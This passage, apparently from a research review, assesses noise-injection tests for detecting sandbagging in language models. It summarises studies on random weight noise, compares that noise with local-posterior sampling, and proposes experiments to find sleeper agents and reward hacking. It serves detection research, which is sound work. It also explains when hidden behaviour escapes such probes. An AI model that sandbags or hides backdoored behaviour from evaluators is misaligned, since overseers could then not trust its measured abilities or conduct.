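The sandbagging test assumes that noise seldom helps a model that is already doing its best. Gan and Isola (2026) cast doubt on this in *Neural Thickets*. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The share of noisy copies that beat the original on a task grew with model size, and for some tasks most copies were better. Copies that gained on one task tended to lose on others.

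Gan and Isola did not think hidden sandbagging could explain the gains. Combining the best noisy copies also improved the base version of OLMo 3 7B, whose training data and methods are public and include no deliberate sandbagging. Many of the gains were superficial. For a three-billion-weight Qwen model on school maths, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems the original had got wrong.

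Later work suggests that changing the weights may not matter much. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the model untouched and added a fixed random bias to its output scores for each token. After the same kind of selection, this recovered the gains from weight noise. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models, kept the best 20 of each and tested them on new questions. For 12 of the models, some of the 20 copies still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of them did.

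A rise in score under noise is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, especially in a large model. A fairer test would choose the noise using half of the questions and measure the gain on the rest. It would also test the effect of adding random biases to the outputs. If those raised the score just as much, there would be no reason to attribute the gain to a disrupted mechanism inside the network.

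### Noise compared with draws from the local posterior

Adding Gaussian noise is equivalent to sampling at $n\beta = 0$. The noise in *Neural Thickets* corresponds to $\gamma = 1{,}000{,}000$, a pull strong enough to keep Ji and colleagues' draws local. Loss traces combine all the draws, whereas the sandbagging tests look for a single altered model that does something revealing.

Favouring low loss could make hidden behaviour harder to find. Suppose a draw switches on a hidden behaviour for ordinary inputs and so raises the average loss by 0.1. At $n\beta = 30$, the local posterior makes this draw about 20 times less probable, relative to harmless draws, than plain noise would. Wu and Wang instead looked for changes that raise the loss.

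The same preference might help detect sandbagging. If the sampling data are ordinary text that never prompts the model to underperform, they constrain the weights behind its general abilities but leave those behind the underperformance free to move. The draws might then disable the sandbagging while leaving the model otherwise competent, which would raise its score on the suspicious test. This wouldn't work if ordinary text doesn't use the concealed skill either, because the draws would damage that skill too. It also requires an $n\beta$ large enough for the data to matter, which Ji and colleagues had trouble achieving without moving the weights too far.

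Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Nobody seems to have published work using draws from the local posterior to look for emergent misalignment or for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, either. Published work also seems not to have used these draws to look for sleeper agents, language models with planted conditional behaviour, when the tester has no triggered prompts. Taylor and colleagues have released their models, so anyone with enough computing power could run the sampler on Cedar and Oak and compare the results with those from plain noise that raises the ordinary loss by the same amount.
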